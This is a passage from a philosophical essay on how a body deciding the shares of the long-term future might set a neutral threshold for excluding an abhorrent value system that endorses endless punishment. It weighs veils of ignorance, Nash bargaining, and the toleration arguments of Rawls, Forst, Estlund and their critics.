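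The surveys do show that people's views about errors affect their decisions. When Garrett and Mitchell gave mock jurors the same evidence, those who most wanted to avoid false acquittals convicted 58% of the time, compared with 25% for those who most wanted to avoid false convictions. Garrett and Mitchell suggest that jurors may understand the burden of proof and try to apply it in good faith, but that their attitude to the errors may change how they see the evidence.

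Reminding people of the convention may not help. In a follow-up study, some participants read a version of a burglary trial in which the defence lawyer reminded the jury of Blackstone's maxim. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice reports that the reminder did not shift jurors already inclined to convict. The researchers have tried only this wording, and another might work better. But if the result holds up, a body could write a *k* of 10 into its rules and still find that panel members who feared wrongful inclusion reported higher credences that R was abhorrent. *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013) concludes that trusting someone as a source of information ideally includes relying on their attitude towards the consequences of their work. R's holders and critics would have little reason to trust each other in this way.

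### Acting only when every ratio agrees

Laudan and Saunders expect that people can probably finesse whatever disagreement remains. One way to do this would be to stop looking for a single ratio and act only when every ratio in some range gives the same answer. With a range from 0.1 to 10, the body excludes R if its credence is above 91% and includes it if the credence is below 9%. Neither side can complain about *k* in those cases, because its own ratio would have led to the same decision. In between, the rule gives no answer, and the wider the range, the more often this happens:

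| Range of *k* | Include below | Exclude above | Width of the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 1/10 to 10 | 9% | 91% | 82 |
| 1/100 to 100 | 1% | 99% | 98 |

Wilholt describes the same trade-off in science. He calls the rate at which a method produces definite results its power, and notes that high reliability is usually easy to achieve if you don't mind getting few results. But the body, unlike a scientist, can't leave its question open.

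The rule also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. If the holders announce that their ratio is really 100, the body can no longer exclude R at a credence of 95%. To prevent this, the body would have to judge which ratios were sincere or reasonable enough to count, and the two sides would disagree about that too.

At a credence of 30% or 60%, the outcome depends entirely on the default, and which default is fairer is also in dispute. If R gets its share unless every ratio favours exclusion, the body excludes it only above 91%, as it would if the holders alone had set *k*. If R is shut out unless every ratio favours inclusion, the body includes it only below 9%, as it would if the critics alone had set *k*.

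## Would a veil of ignorance or a bargain give a neutral price?

R's critics and holders each know which ratio and default would suit them. An old remedy in economics and political philosophy is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know which side they were on. If that fails, the two sides could negotiate a ratio while knowing which values they hold.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

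Suppose a wealthy capitalist prefers capitalism to socialism because socialism would make him a minor official. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, calls this a personal preference, not a moral judgment. It would be a moral judgment if the man chose as though he had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. With *n* people, he would have a 1/*n* chance of being each one, so his expected utility would equal the society's average utility, and he should choose the system with the higher average.

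In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also hides people's places from them, but he doesn't let them assign probabilities to those places. Teaching notes from Pomona College (2024) reproduce his objection that there seem to be no objective grounds for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. His choosers use the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, so they protect whoever would be worst off.

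Harsanyi thinks maximin is irrational. Under maximin, a New Yorker would have to take a tedious, badly paid job at home over an excellent one in Chicago, because the plane to Chicago might crash. He adds that people who follow maximin are still using probabilities, since they act as if they were almost certain to end up in the worst place. This is a good argument for using some probabilities, but it doesn't show that they should be equal. Harsanyi defends equal chances with the principle of indifference, which gives the same probability to possibilities we know nothing about. He also allows that the assumption may express a "purely moral principle" of giving everyone's interests the same initial weight.

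For a dispute about R, the veil has to hide which value system each party holds. Harsanyi's version comes close to this, because the chooser has to imagine having other people's preferences as well as their circumstances. His example is a dormitory that serves a lot of fish. We have to judge whether this is fair by the students' taste for fish rather than our own.

### Ten parties, one of whom holds R

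Suppose ten parties will share the future and one of them holds R. For now, we ignore credences and consider only how much each party minds the outcome. If R is excluded, its holder loses 100 and nobody else loses anything. If R is included, each of the other nine loses either 5 or 20.

| Cost of inclusion to each of the nine | Total cost of including R | Total cost of excluding R | Equal chances | Maximin | Equal chances, ignoring R's satisfaction |
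|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 100 | include | include | exclude |
| 20 | 180 | 100 | exclude | include | exclude |

If the parties assume an equal chance of ending up in each place, they compare total losses, and the break-even point is a loss of about 11 for each of the nine. Under maximin, they consider only the worst place, which is that of R's holder after exclusion, so they include R in both cases. They would still include R if a million parties objected, as long as none of them lost more than 100.

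The last column shows what happens if the satisfaction of R's holder counts for nothing. Excluding R then loses nothing that counts, so exclusion wins whenever inclusion makes anyone worse off. A partial discount can also be enough. If each of the others loses 5 from inclusion, exclusion wins once the holder's satisfaction counts for less than 45% of its full value. Critics may well want such a discount, since they see no merit in someone's satisfaction at another person's endless agony. Harsanyi, in other work, left malicious preferences out of the count, but R's holders would deny that a desire for justice is malicious. The parties need to settle how much the holder's satisfaction counts before they can use the veil.

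Counting the satisfaction in full is also a ruling, and an odd one, because it treats endless punishment like fish in a dormitory. Critics don't think torture becomes acceptable when enough people want it, and R's holders don't think their wanting punishment is what makes it just. Harsanyi takes people's willingness to run risks for a goal as a sign of how important it is to them, and would count a strong desire for a university education on that basis. By the same reasoning, a more fanatical holder of R would have a stronger claim. If the holder's loss rose from 100 to 200, the parties would include R even if each of the others lost 20 as a result.

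So far, nobody behind the veil would be punished under R. If we add an eleventh party who would be, and who would lose 1,000 from inclusion, both rules exclude R, because the total cost of including it is at least 1,045 and the worst position is now that of the person punished. R's holders will object that a wrongdoer's suffering shouldn't count like anyone else's. If inclusion cost the other nine 5 each, R would get its share provided the parties counted less than 5.5% of the 1,000, but average utility counts all of it. Harsanyi's veil therefore counts both the holders' satisfaction, as the holders think it should, and deserved suffering, as the critics think it should.

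Under maximin, the decision depends on whether the people R would punish are among the parties. Maximin is also incompatible with an exclusion threshold because it ignores probabilities. The decision is the same whether the evaluator is 1% or 99% sure that R is abhorrent.

Choosing what the veil hides is another moral decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, it hides facts that would be morally irrelevant to the choice of principles, such as people's sex and religious beliefs, and constraints of this kind carry the specifically moral part of the argument. People who disagree about transubstantiation might accept that their beliefs are irrelevant to how much each should get. R's critics think that what R's holders would do with their share is the most relevant fact about them. (Rawls discussed whether to tolerate intolerant groups as a separate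 question.)

### People or value systems?

Behind the veil, the parties can get a cost ratio by averaging everyone's estimate of the cost of each error. In the earlier example, the critics put wrongful inclusion at 100 and wrongful exclusion at 10, and the holders said the reverse. With nine critics and one holder, the average cost is 91 for wrongful inclusion and 19 for wrongful exclusion. This makes *k* about 0.21 and the threshold 17%.

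But the parties were not supposed to know which value system they hold, and there may be only two. If they are equally likely to hold either, each error has an average loss of 55, so *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. At a credence of 0.30, the body excludes R if it counts people and includes R if it counts value systems.

The principle of indifference can't settle which of these methods to use, for the same reason that it couldn't settle whether to spread *k* or 1/*k* evenly. Harsanyi's moral principle supports counting people. However, a headcount is awkward over the long-term future, because the holders of a value system with a large share of resources can raise more people who share it, so the numbers depend partly on whom the body excludes. Counting value systems has a different weakness, which is that the threshold falls back to 17% if the critics split into nine denominations that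 differ only on minor points.

### A veil for basic principles

Michael Lynch has proposed a veil of ignorance for disputes about principles of reasoning, which might seem a better model for R than a veil over people's social positions. In *Truth and Freedom*, he discusses creationists who trust scripture over science about the age of the Earth. He argues that nobody can defend their most basic methods of forming beliefs without relying on those methods, so the defense won't persuade anyone who distrusts them.

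Lynch therefore imagines players choosing methods for Parallel Earth, a planet that looks just like ours and where they will live after the game. Its schools will teach the methods they choose, and its officials will use them to award research grants. The players don't know their future social position or which methods will be reliable there. Lynch expects them to choose open methods, such as observation and experiment, because everyone can use these, whereas a secret method might leave them at the mercy of the few people who knew it. *Choosing epistemic methods* (2013) explains that the players may use whatever methods they already have when deciding, but may not assume that those methods will be reliable on the new planet.

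Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, argues that deep disagreements can be over fundamental normative principles as well as the epistemic ones Lynch discusses. The dispute about R seems to qualify. But the players in Lynch's game don't know how reliable each method is, and they choose using their own values. Whitcomb, in a review of Lynch's book *In Praise of Reason*, suggests that religious extremists might therefore choose Bible interpretation for Parallel Earth, because they would still value respecting God.

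If players in a moral version of the game keep their moral values, R's holders will still believe in endless punishment and will choose a ratio of 10, as before. If the game hides those values too, players can choose only out of self-interest, and they may choose a low ratio for fear of being punished. R's holders can then reply that a criminal's wish to escape punishment is no argument against punishing him.

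Lynch acknowledges that his game relies on values. He concludes that we often have to ground basic epistemic principles in democratic values. This is reasonable if the two sides disagree about geology but share a commitment to democracy. But R's holders and critics disagree about whether wrongdoers' interests count equally, so appealing to equal respect would decide much of the case.

Machuca (2013), also reviewing *In Praise of Reason*, objects that the game gives people practical reasons to adopt a method, not evidence that the method is reliable. This matters less for R, because the body needs a ratio to act on and could accept a practical reason for choosing one. But openness doesn't determine which ratio to choose, since a body can publish and consistently apply a ratio of 1/100 as easily as a ratio of 10. Whitcomb similarly objects to the original game that a rule of remaining agnostic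 about everything is transparent and repeatable, but silly.

Limiting which reasons players may give also has a drawback. Lagewaard (2021), in *An agonistic response to deep disagreement*, warns that Lynch's restrictions could exclude the reasons of marginalised people. R's holders would make much the same objection to a game that forbade them to mention desert.

### What happens when people imagine the error happening to them?

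*Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free*, from the American Judges Association, describes a study Nicholas Scurich published in 2015. He asked over 500 US adults whether a wrongful conviction or a wrongful acquittal was worse as a matter of policy, and by how much. A majority said wrongful conviction, though they varied considerably on how much worse it was. He also asked which error's consequences they would personally prefer to endure, and over 25% effectively switched their preference.

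Scurich describes the personal question as a veil of ignorance, but it differs from Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's chooser might turn out to be anybody, including one of the many people neither error affects, and must consider how many people are in each position. Scurich's respondents compared two fates. Someone could sensibly think it worse to go to prison for another person's crime than to be a released criminal's next victim, and still prefer a policy that avoids wrongful acquittals because each one may create several victims. That person would have switched answers without being inconsistent. Some respondents would probably also have switched if asked the same question twice.

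Even if every switch was genuine, the result shows only that the standpoint affects the price, which doesn't make the personal standpoint neutral. The personal question may draw more self-interested answers than the policy question, since people answer it by choosing which error they would rather suffer themselves. An impartial judge would also want to know how bad each error was for people with different fears and lives.

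A veil is more useful where people favour a policy because its harms will fall on somebody else. *Preferences for criminal justice error types* reports US evidence that gender, race and concern about crime affect which trial error people would rather avoid, as we would expect if some of them were protecting themselves. It also finds support for a theory that these preferences are partly intrinsic. If people didn't know their own race, gender or risk of becoming a victim, the self-protective part might disappear, but the intrinsic part could remain.

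Most of the disagreement over R would remain without personal stakes, and each side would keep the same ratio. Few of R's critics expect to be punished under it. Its holders do stand to receive a share, but they want it because of what they believe about punishment.

### Letting the two sides bargain

Unlike a veil of ignorance, bargaining doesn't require people to forget what they value. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes how the philosopher Ryan Muldoon rejects the impartial "View from Nowhere" that he associates with Rawls in favor of a "View from Everywhere". On that view, political decisions draw on citizens' actual perspectives through bargaining. Bargaining over R would aim for a ratio that both sides accept.

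The standard way to predict or recommend a settlement comes from the mathematician John Nash. For each possible agreement, work out how much each side gains compared with what it would get if talks failed, called the disagreement point. Then multiply the gains and choose the agreement with the largest product:

$$(u_{\text{critics}} - d_{\text{critics}}) \times (u_{\text{holders}} - d_{\text{holders}})$$

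Here *u* is a side's utility from the agreement and *d* is its utility if talks fail. One advantage over adding up the two sides' losses is that the holders gain nothing by using a bigger scale. If they multiply all their figures by ten, every product also becomes ten times larger and the same agreement wins.

Suppose the two sides bargain over a threshold between the critics' 9% and the holders' 91%, and each side's utility falls linearly from 1 at its own threshold to 0 at its opponent's. The two utilities then add up to 1 for any agreement, and Nash's solution gives each side the utility it would have had without a deal plus half of what remains of that total.

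| What happens if talks fail | Critics get | Holders get | Agreed threshold | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side is as badly off as under its opponent's threshold | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| Critics shut R out after a costly conflict | 0.6 | 0 | 25% | 0.34 |
| Holders secure R's share after a costly conflict | 0 | 0.6 | 75% | 2.9 |

In the second row, the critics can get 0.6 without a deal, so the two sides split the remaining 0.4 evenly and the critics end up with 0.8. At a credence of 0.30, the body would exclude R only in this row. At 0.60, it would include R only in the third row. Each side has the same values in every row, and the rows differ only in what the sides could get without an agreement.

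Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's bargaining solution to one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, treating the theories as the bargainers. They call the disagreement point, which is the outcome if no deal is reached, crucial because a party with little to gain from a deal is in a stronger position. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no real outcome of failed talks to use, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose one. They consider the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it, and doing nothing.

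These choices would matter for R too. If the body drew lots among nine critics and one holder to decide whose ratio to use, there would be a 90% chance of using a critic's. A bargain with that lottery as its disagreement point gives a threshold of 17%, the same as Harsanyi's veil gives when it counts people. If doing nothing meant leaving R's share unused, R would be excluded until the holders got the critics to agree, and the holders would object to that default as they did before.

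Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also give more weight to theories that the person thinks more likely. This solves the problem of splitting, because two copies of a theory, each with half the credence, together have the same effect as the original. But a body that weighted the two sides by its own opinion of R would use its credence twice, once to set the threshold and again to decide whether R met it. With the first row's disagreement point, a credence of 0.30 that R is abhorrent would give the critics 30% of the weight and set the threshold at 66%. A credence of 0.60 would lower the threshold to 42%, so the body would need less confidence to exclude R because it already had more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, even for moral uncertainty, bargaining is worse overall than at least one way of maximising expected moral value.

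Real parties can also try to worsen what their opponents would get without a deal. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, analyses compromises between agents with different values who live too far apart in a large universe to communicate. He shows that if players choose their fallback actions to improve their bargaining position, Nash's solution can leave someone worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. R's holders would have an advantage because they could threaten to punish more people with whatever resources they already control, and critics would concede more to prevent this if they cared more about the victims.

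A deal between some parties can also hurt others. Treutlein finds that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise, and that cooperation between two players can leave a third worse off than no cooperation would. The nine critics might settle among themselves and shut out R's holder. Or they might agree with the holder on a threshold of 50% in return for concessions elsewhere. If the body then included R, most of the harm would fall on the people R would punish.

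Those people therefore have a strong claim to take part. If they can veto an agreement, they will presumably reject any ratio that might let R in. If they can't take part, the critics and holders of R will decide how much their suffering counts. The body also has to decide whether to invite R's holders. If it does, a fair settlement will require their consent, as though R were one more legitimate interest. If it invites only the holders of value systems it already considers decent, it has to decide whether R is decent before the bargaining starts.

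## Can the limit rest on a standard that everyone must accept?

The body could adopt a test of admission that nobody can fairly reject. If R failed it, R's holders could not fairly complain about being excluded, and nobody would have to decide or negotiate how much worse one error is than the other.

### Rawls on the intolerant

John Rawls proposed a test like this for religious sects that would deny other people their freedom. He thought such a sect can't complain if others deny it the same freedom, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept.

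An intolerant believer might reply that he isn't making an exception for himself, because his principle is that everyone should obey God and accept the truth. Rawls answers that this principle doesn't settle who may decide what God requires. People choosing behind a veil of ignorance would all insist on deciding that for themselves, so no sect may use the law to impose its own answer.

According to the entry on toleration in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* (2015), edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, Rawls thought that even if an intolerant sect has no right to complain, it is a fallacy to conclude that tolerant people may suppress it whenever they like, because other people may object to an injustice. He would restrict the sect's freedom only when tolerant people sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and free institutions are in danger. Otherwise he expected the sect to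 become more tolerant as its members came to value a constitution that protected them, unless it was very strong from the start or grew too fast.

Whether a sect endangers anyone's freedom is largely a question of fact, so people who disagree about values can still discuss it. Rawls contrasts Rousseau with Aquinas on this point. Rousseau refused to tolerate religions that taught there was no salvation outside the church, because he thought people could not live in peace with neighbours they believed to be damned. Aquinas defended executing heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith was worse than forging money, which rulers already punished with death. Experience could show that Rousseau was wrong, and Rawls thinks it has, but it could not refute Aquinas, whose argument rested on dogma. R's critics may be drawn to Rousseau's argument, since people who want to punish wrongdoers forever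 sound like dangerous neighbours. But the critics would need evidence that R's holders are dangerous.

They would also have to decide how likely the danger must be before they act. Someone who thinks that losing a free constitution would be 19 times as bad as needlessly restricting a peaceful sect should act on any chance of danger above 5%. This threshold again depends on how much worse one error is than the other, although tolerant people could discuss that without first agreeing about God or what people deserve.

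More seriously, Rawls's test lets in some value systems that look abhorrent. Suppose R's holders support a free constitution, let everyone else live as they please, and punish only people who do wrong within their own share.

| Value system | Does it endanger other people's freedom? | Result of Rawls's test |
|---|---|---|
| A small sect that would ban other faiths if it could | No | leave it alone |
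| A fast-growing sect with the same aim | Yes | restrict it |
| R, punishing wrongdoers everywhere | Yes | restrict it |
| R, punishing only within its own share | Not outside its share | leave it alone |

The holders in the last row don't deny anyone else a share, so they can complain if the body denies them one. A system whose holders bred animals to watch them suffer would be included for similar reasons.

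Critics can reply that the people R punishes lose their freedom too. But every society with prisons takes freedom from wrongdoers, and R's holders say they are doing the same. Critics would need a theory of just punishment to show that R's punishments are different. Rawls's wider theory of justice might supply one, but R's holders could reject it, whereas his argument about complaints was attractive because it held people to principles they already accepted.

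### Forst's two tests

If the body draws a stricter limit that excludes the peaceful version of R, people who hold that version can accuse the body of intolerance. In *Toleration and Democracy* (2014), the philosopher Rainer Forst calls this the paradox of drawing the limits. Toleration has to stop somewhere, but wherever the line is drawn, the people it excludes will see it as arbitrary and intolerant. One of his examples is the proposal to ban the far-right National Democratic Party of Germany, which supporters see as marking the limits of democratic toleration and opponents see as intolerant.

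Forst also discusses the paradox in a chapter of McKinnon and Castiglione's *The culture of toleration in diverse societies* (2003), where he cites Stanley Fish's 1997 article *Mission Impossible* as concluding that there is no "true" tolerance. On Fish's view, no limit is neutral, because any limit enforces the values of the people who drew it. Some liberals take this objection seriously. Nagel, in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, mentions the suspicion that liberal impartiality is "a sham" that favours secular and individualistic values over religion. He answers that liberals in the United States have shown some good faith by defending the free speech of people they detest. Fish could accept this as evidence of sincerity, since people can sincerely hold values that others reject.

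Forst's own solution depends on who draws the limit and what they owe to the people outside it. In an older form of toleration, which he calls the permission conception, an authority lets a minority live by its beliefs on terms that the authority alone sets, as the French crown did for Protestants in the Edict of Nantes in 1598. If R's critics chose *k* by their own values and then admitted R, they would be tolerating it in much the same way. Forst prefers a respect conception, on which citizens owe one another reasons for any rule that binds them all. He calls this a right to justification, and the reasons must pass two tests, reciprocity and generality.

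Reciprocity has two parts. People may not refuse others what they claim for themselves (reciprocity of contents), and they may not assume that others share their values and interests, especially by appealing to higher truths that the others don't accept (reciprocity of reasons). Generality means that everyone affected, not just the dominant groups, must in principle be able to share the reasons. Forst argues that same-sex marriage meets this standard, because its supporters are asking for rights that others already have, while the religious case against it relies on beliefs that many citizens don't hold. Opponents may still live by those beliefs without doubting them, as long as they recognise that others can reasonably disagree.

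A sincere holder of R satisfies reciprocity of contents. She would accept endless punishment if she committed the same crimes, so she isn't claiming anything that she denies to others. Forst considers a similar case in his chapter for McKinnon and Castiglione. Someone wants to force others to accept what she regards as the truth, and says she would gladly accept the same treatment in their place. He thinks she still violates reciprocity, because she has exempted her own view of the truth from the need for justification. R's holder violates reciprocity in the same way if her only reason for the punishment is a doctrine of desert that the people she punishes don't share.

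R also seems to fail the test of generality, since the people it would punish are among those affected. R's holders will point out that few convicts agree with their sentences, but a thief who wants his own belongings protected has a reason to accept some punishment for theft. It is hard to think of a similar reason to accept punishment that continues long after it has stopped protecting anyone. R might pass if it punished only believers who had agreed to it and could change their minds, but then the punishment would not be endless for anyone who wanted it to stop.

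This is a strong argument against R, and it doesn't require a cost ratio. It relies on the claim that even the worst wrongdoers are owed reasons. People who hold R may say that such wrongdoers have forfeited their right to reasons, but Forst holds that nobody may deny another person the right to justification.

Forst's tests are less useful for choosing a threshold. Suppose R's holders would exclude a rival system that honours the worst murderers at a credence of 60% that it is abhorrent. They couldn't then consistently demand a threshold of 91% for R. But they could demand 91% for both systems, and R's critics could demand 9% for both. Each side would be treating the two systems alike, so reciprocity of contents gives no basis for choosing between the figures. Reciprocity of reasons doesn't help either, because both sides base their figures on views about deserved suffering that the other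 side rejects.

### Can anyone reasonably reject the tests?

Forst thinks his tests escape the paradox because nobody can reasonably reject them. He defines being reasonable partly as accepting that we owe other people reasons that satisfy reciprocity and generality. He also says it is a misuse of the word "intolerance" to apply it both to silencing people and to stopping those who silence them. In his view, anyone who violates this basic form of mutual respect can't claim to be a victim of intolerance.

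Besch (2010) argues in *Diversity and the Limits of Liberal Toleration* that people can reasonably reject the tests because the tests depend on constructivism, the view that a moral or political principle is correct at least partly because everyone concerned could accept it. Moral realists think a principle is correct for some other reason, and that people who understand it properly will accept it because it is correct. Intelligent and conscientious philosophers have long disagreed about which view is right.

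Besch asks whether their disagreement is reasonable. If it is, Forst's tests are open to reasonable disagreement and don't meet his own condition for a tolerant limit. If Forst says it isn't, he has to explain why. He can't answer that reasonable people accept the tests, because that is the point in dispute. If he justifies the tests in some other way, the limit will rest on that justification and no longer on what it means to be reasonable. Besch and Lee later made the same complaint about the definition in *Toleration, Reasonableness, and Power*. People whom Forst defines as accepting the tests can't consistently reject them, but this doesn't help justify the tests because "the circle is too narrow".

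Constructivists also face a problem when they apply their view to itself. Suppose a claim is correct only if everyone concerned can accept it. Moral realists can't accept this view without giving up a central part of their outlook, so by its own standard it isn't correct. If being reasonable means accepting only claims that pass the test, Besch says, "it would be unreasonable to be reasonable". He concludes that Forst can't consistently define reasonableness by such tests, use them to set the limits of toleration, and also require those limits to be beyond reasonable disagreement. He doesn't conclude that everyone must abandon the tests.

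Forst's best reply probably starts from his view, in his chapter for McKinnon and Castiglione, that people living together cannot avoid claiming that some norms are valid for everyone. People who hold R make such a claim when they say that wrongdoers deserve endless punishment. If they then complain that the body has excluded them without good reason, they are treating themselves as people it owes reasons to. They would need to explain why the people they punish aren't owed reasons too.

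This works against holders who refuse to give reasons at all, but others can accept that they owe people reasons without accepting constructivism. Besch points out that one can try to give people reasons they could accept without thinking that their acceptance makes the reasons good. R's holders could tell the people they punish that the reasons are sound, and that anyone who saw their own crimes clearly would agree. Forst could reply that this shows too little respect for those people. Many critics of R would agree with him, but he would then be relying on a moral view about respect that R's holders haven't accepted just by joining the argument.

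### Estlund's argument

A more general argument shows why self-acceptance can't justify a standard. *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (Estlund 1998) examines Rawls's later view, political liberalism, which holds that political arguments may use only premises that all reasonable citizens can accept. Estlund is sympathetic to this view but thinks its supporters have to make a claim about truth that Rawls wanted to avoid.

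Estlund begins with a more abstract rule. Let C be any group of people. The rule allows a premise into political arguments only if every member of C can accept it, and it requires nobody else's acceptance. Political liberals use the rule in their own arguments, so every member of C must be able to accept the rule itself. Estlund sees no good reason to exempt it, because the moral reasons for giving people a veto over other principles apply to this one too, and a rule that exempted itself would be dogmatic.

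Suppose C consists of redheads. Many redheads would object to giving a veto to all redheads and nobody else, for the same reasons other people would, so the rule fails its own test. For the rule to pass, all members of C must agree that every member has a veto and nobody else does. Estlund calls such a group insular. He requires insularity because it follows logically from applying the rule to itself, not because he thinks it is fair or sensible.

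Insularity is a demanding condition, but many different groups could meet it. Estlund asks us to suppose that the Branch Davidians do. (Many members of this religious group died in a confrontation with federal authorities at Waco, Texas, in 1993.) If each Branch Davidian thinks that all Branch Davidians and nobody else should have a veto, a rule that gives them the veto will pass its own test. Reasonable citizens may also accept a rule that gives them the veto, but this can't show that their rule is the right one, because the Branch Davidians accept theirs too. We also can't adopt both rules, since each group denies a veto to outsiders.

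The same thing happens if the body says that a threshold for R must be acceptable to everyone in some group:

| Group C | Would all its members accept the rule? | Threshold they would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Redheads | No, many would object to it | none |
| Everyone | No, if critics and holders refuse each other a veto | none |
| R's critics | Yes, if they are insular | 9% |
| R's holders | Yes, if they are insular | 91% |

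The critics and the holders can each have a consistent rule that all of its intended judges accept, so neither side can use consistency or acceptance to show that its rule is better.

Estlund concludes that political liberals have to assert their rule as true. By this he means only that they must assert it sincerely, which doesn't require a theory of truth or a complete moral philosophy. The other premises of political argument need not be true, as long as reasonable citizens accept them. He compares this with an official who doesn't believe that smoking causes cancer but can still justify a smoking regulation by citing the US Food and Drug Administration's finding that it does, if a valid rule gives such findings authority. The body could similarly use a *k* of 10 without all its members believing that one error is ten times as bad as the other. But some rule would have to authorise the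 figure, and somebody would have to assert that rule as true.

A Branch Davidian can say that his rule is the true one. Estlund accepts this, but replies that the two claims are not equally good, because at most one is correct. Nobody gets to decide for everyone else which one it is. This is a good answer to the philosophical question of what could make one group's rule authoritative, but it doesn't give the body a way to find out which rule is true, or give the other side a reason to accept the body's opinion. Estlund says that requiring truth might make no political difference.

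### How easily can a group be insular?

Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, doubts that broad-minded groups can satisfy Estlund's condition. Suppose nine political views are numbered 1 to 9 in a row, and the holders of each regard only views up to two places away as reasonable. No choice of C then satisfies the condition. If C consists of views 4, 5 and 6, all three groups recognise one another, but the holders of view 4 would also give a veto to views 2 and 3, which are outside C. If C runs from 3 to 7 instead, the holders of view 3 would deny a veto to views 6 and 7, which are inside it.

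For a broad C to be insular, people at one end would have to accept a distant view at the other end as reasonable but reject a very similar view just outside their own end. Lister finds this implausible. A sect avoids the problem if its members agree on who the believers are and think only believers deserve a veto. People who ignore outsiders may therefore pass the test more easily than people who take many other views seriously, which is strange for a test of tolerance.

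In later work, Estlund made accepting the correct standard part of what qualifies someone for a veto, so everyone who qualifies automatically accepts it. Lister objects that this makes the rule dogmatic after all, because its acceptance by qualified people no longer tests anything. A body that did the same with R could say that only people who reject endless punishment are qualified to judge it, and then report that all qualified people agree.

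A rule requiring unanimity also needs a default, and Lister points out that people may reasonably disagree about which option amounts to doing nothing. A law against domestic assault makes a state more active in that it forbids something that was legal before, but less active in that the state stops treating a person who defends a beaten spouse as the attacker. R's critics and holders could similarly disagree about whether the body uses more power by withholding R's share or by handing over resources and protecting R's control of them.

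### The self-defeat objection

Steven Wall goes further in *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* (2002). He challenges the principle that political power is legitimate only if its rules are justifiable to all reasonable citizens. As Bajaj (2017) explains the objection, people who seem reasonable disagree intensely about this principle, so it isn't justifiable to all of them and fails its own test. Wall thinks its supporters can't simply exempt it, because they want to reconcile people with different moral views and avoid authoritarian politics, and both aims give them reason to justify the principle as well as the rules.

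Estlund distinguishes between a claim that implies its own falsity and one that only excludes itself from political argument. If reasonable people reject the principle of public justification, it might still be true, but a body that used it to justify its decisions would violate it.

Defenders of public justification reply that citizens rarely use the principle as a reason for coercing anyone, and more often use it as a reason for restraint. Lister gives the example of someone who thinks abortion is wrong but recognises that her reasons don't satisfy the principle, and so stops supporting a ban. If only reasons *for* using political power have to be acceptable to everyone, the principle itself doesn't have to be acceptable to everyone in her case.

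Lister also describes an opposite case, in which the principle helps to produce coercion. A follower of John Stuart Mill opposes laws against hate speech because of a controversial view about personal autonomy. Once he sets that view aside, as the principle requires, the remaining reasons favour the laws, so he supports them. The principle's defenders can answer that such cases are unusual, and that citizens will seldom support a law only because of the principle.

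That defence is reasonable for most legislation, but excluding R may well be an exception. If the body withholds R's share because nobody could justify the punishments to the people who would suffer them, the principle is its main reason for acting against R's holders. The body could cite the suffering directly, but the holders deny that deserved suffering counts against R. *Justification, Coercion, and the Place of Public Reason* discusses a more general objection, that accounts of public reason can't justify using force to protect basic rights from deeply illiberal people.

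Another reply is to require agreement only on the laws and let people accept them for different reasons, which philosophers call convergence. R's holders might accept a strict threshold because they fear other value systems, while R's critics accept it because they fear R. But people can also disagree about the principle that laws need this kind of agreement. Billingham's *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* develops Wall's dilemma for this view. If its supporters don't require the principle itself to be acceptable to everyone, they impose it on people who reject it, which is the kind of moral authoritarianism they want to avoid. If they do require this, few laws, if any, will be legitimate.

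As Lister describes it, Nagel responds by weakening the requirement. People may disagree about the conclusion as long as they are interpreting a shared value and using a common method of argument. This makes it easier for the principle to satisfy its own standard. But R's critics and holders both think it is wrong to punish the innocent, and both could claim to be working out what that belief implies about the guilty. If the weaker requirement permits the critics to exclude R on that basis, it may equally permit the holders to include it.

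### Asserting a standard as true

Suppose the body follows Estlund's advice and tells R's holders that nobody may make people suffer without giving them reasons they could accept, that this is true even if R's holders disagree, and that R violates this standard. This argument isn't circular, because "R is abhorrent" isn't one of its premises. Someone could have accepted the standard before hearing of R, and could use it against value systems they liked. They could also accept it and still doubt that R violates it, perhaps thinking that a murderer might come to see endless punishment as just. The argument would be circular if the body's only reason for believing the standard was that it excluded R.

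The standard isn't neutral, though. R's holders could assert a different one, that every wrongdoer must receive what he deserves. They could apply it consistently, accept it for themselves and believe it just as sincerely. If the body enforces the first standard, it takes the critics' side on a moral question. It can defend doing so by arguing that the critics are right, but it can't claim that R's holders have already agreed to it.

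The body may also be unsure whether its standard is true. Suppose its credence is 70% that the standard is true and 90% that R violates the standard if it is true. If the body has no other grounds for thinking R abhorrent, its credence that R is abhorrent is 63%. That falls between the critics' threshold of 9% and the holders' threshold of 91%, so the body still needs a cost ratio to decide whether to exclude R. Estlund's argument explains why the body must assert its standard as true, but not how sure it must be before it excludes anyone.

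## Can repeated weighing remove the dependence on the starting point?

A body that can't choose between a *k* of 0.1 and a *k* of 10 could give each ratio a probability and apply a rule for deciding under that uncertainty. But people also disagree about which rule to use. The body could average *k*, average 1/*k*, use the ratio it thinks most likely to be right, or prepare for the worst. If it is unsure which to do, it needs another rule for choosing among them, and it may doubt that one too.

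Rudner and Jeffrey's dispute raised a similar regress, of probabilities about probabilities, which was harmless because only the average probability affected the decision. That reasoning doesn't work here, because averaging is one of the rules in doubt.

In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli imagines you asking a philosopher called Tim what to do when you are unsure which moral view is right. Tim recommends a rule, and you tell him you are unsure about the rule too. If Tim simply repeats his recommendation, it is hard to see why he didn't tell you at the start to do whatever morality requires. If he offers a second rule for people who doubt the first, the two may conflict, and you may doubt the second as well.

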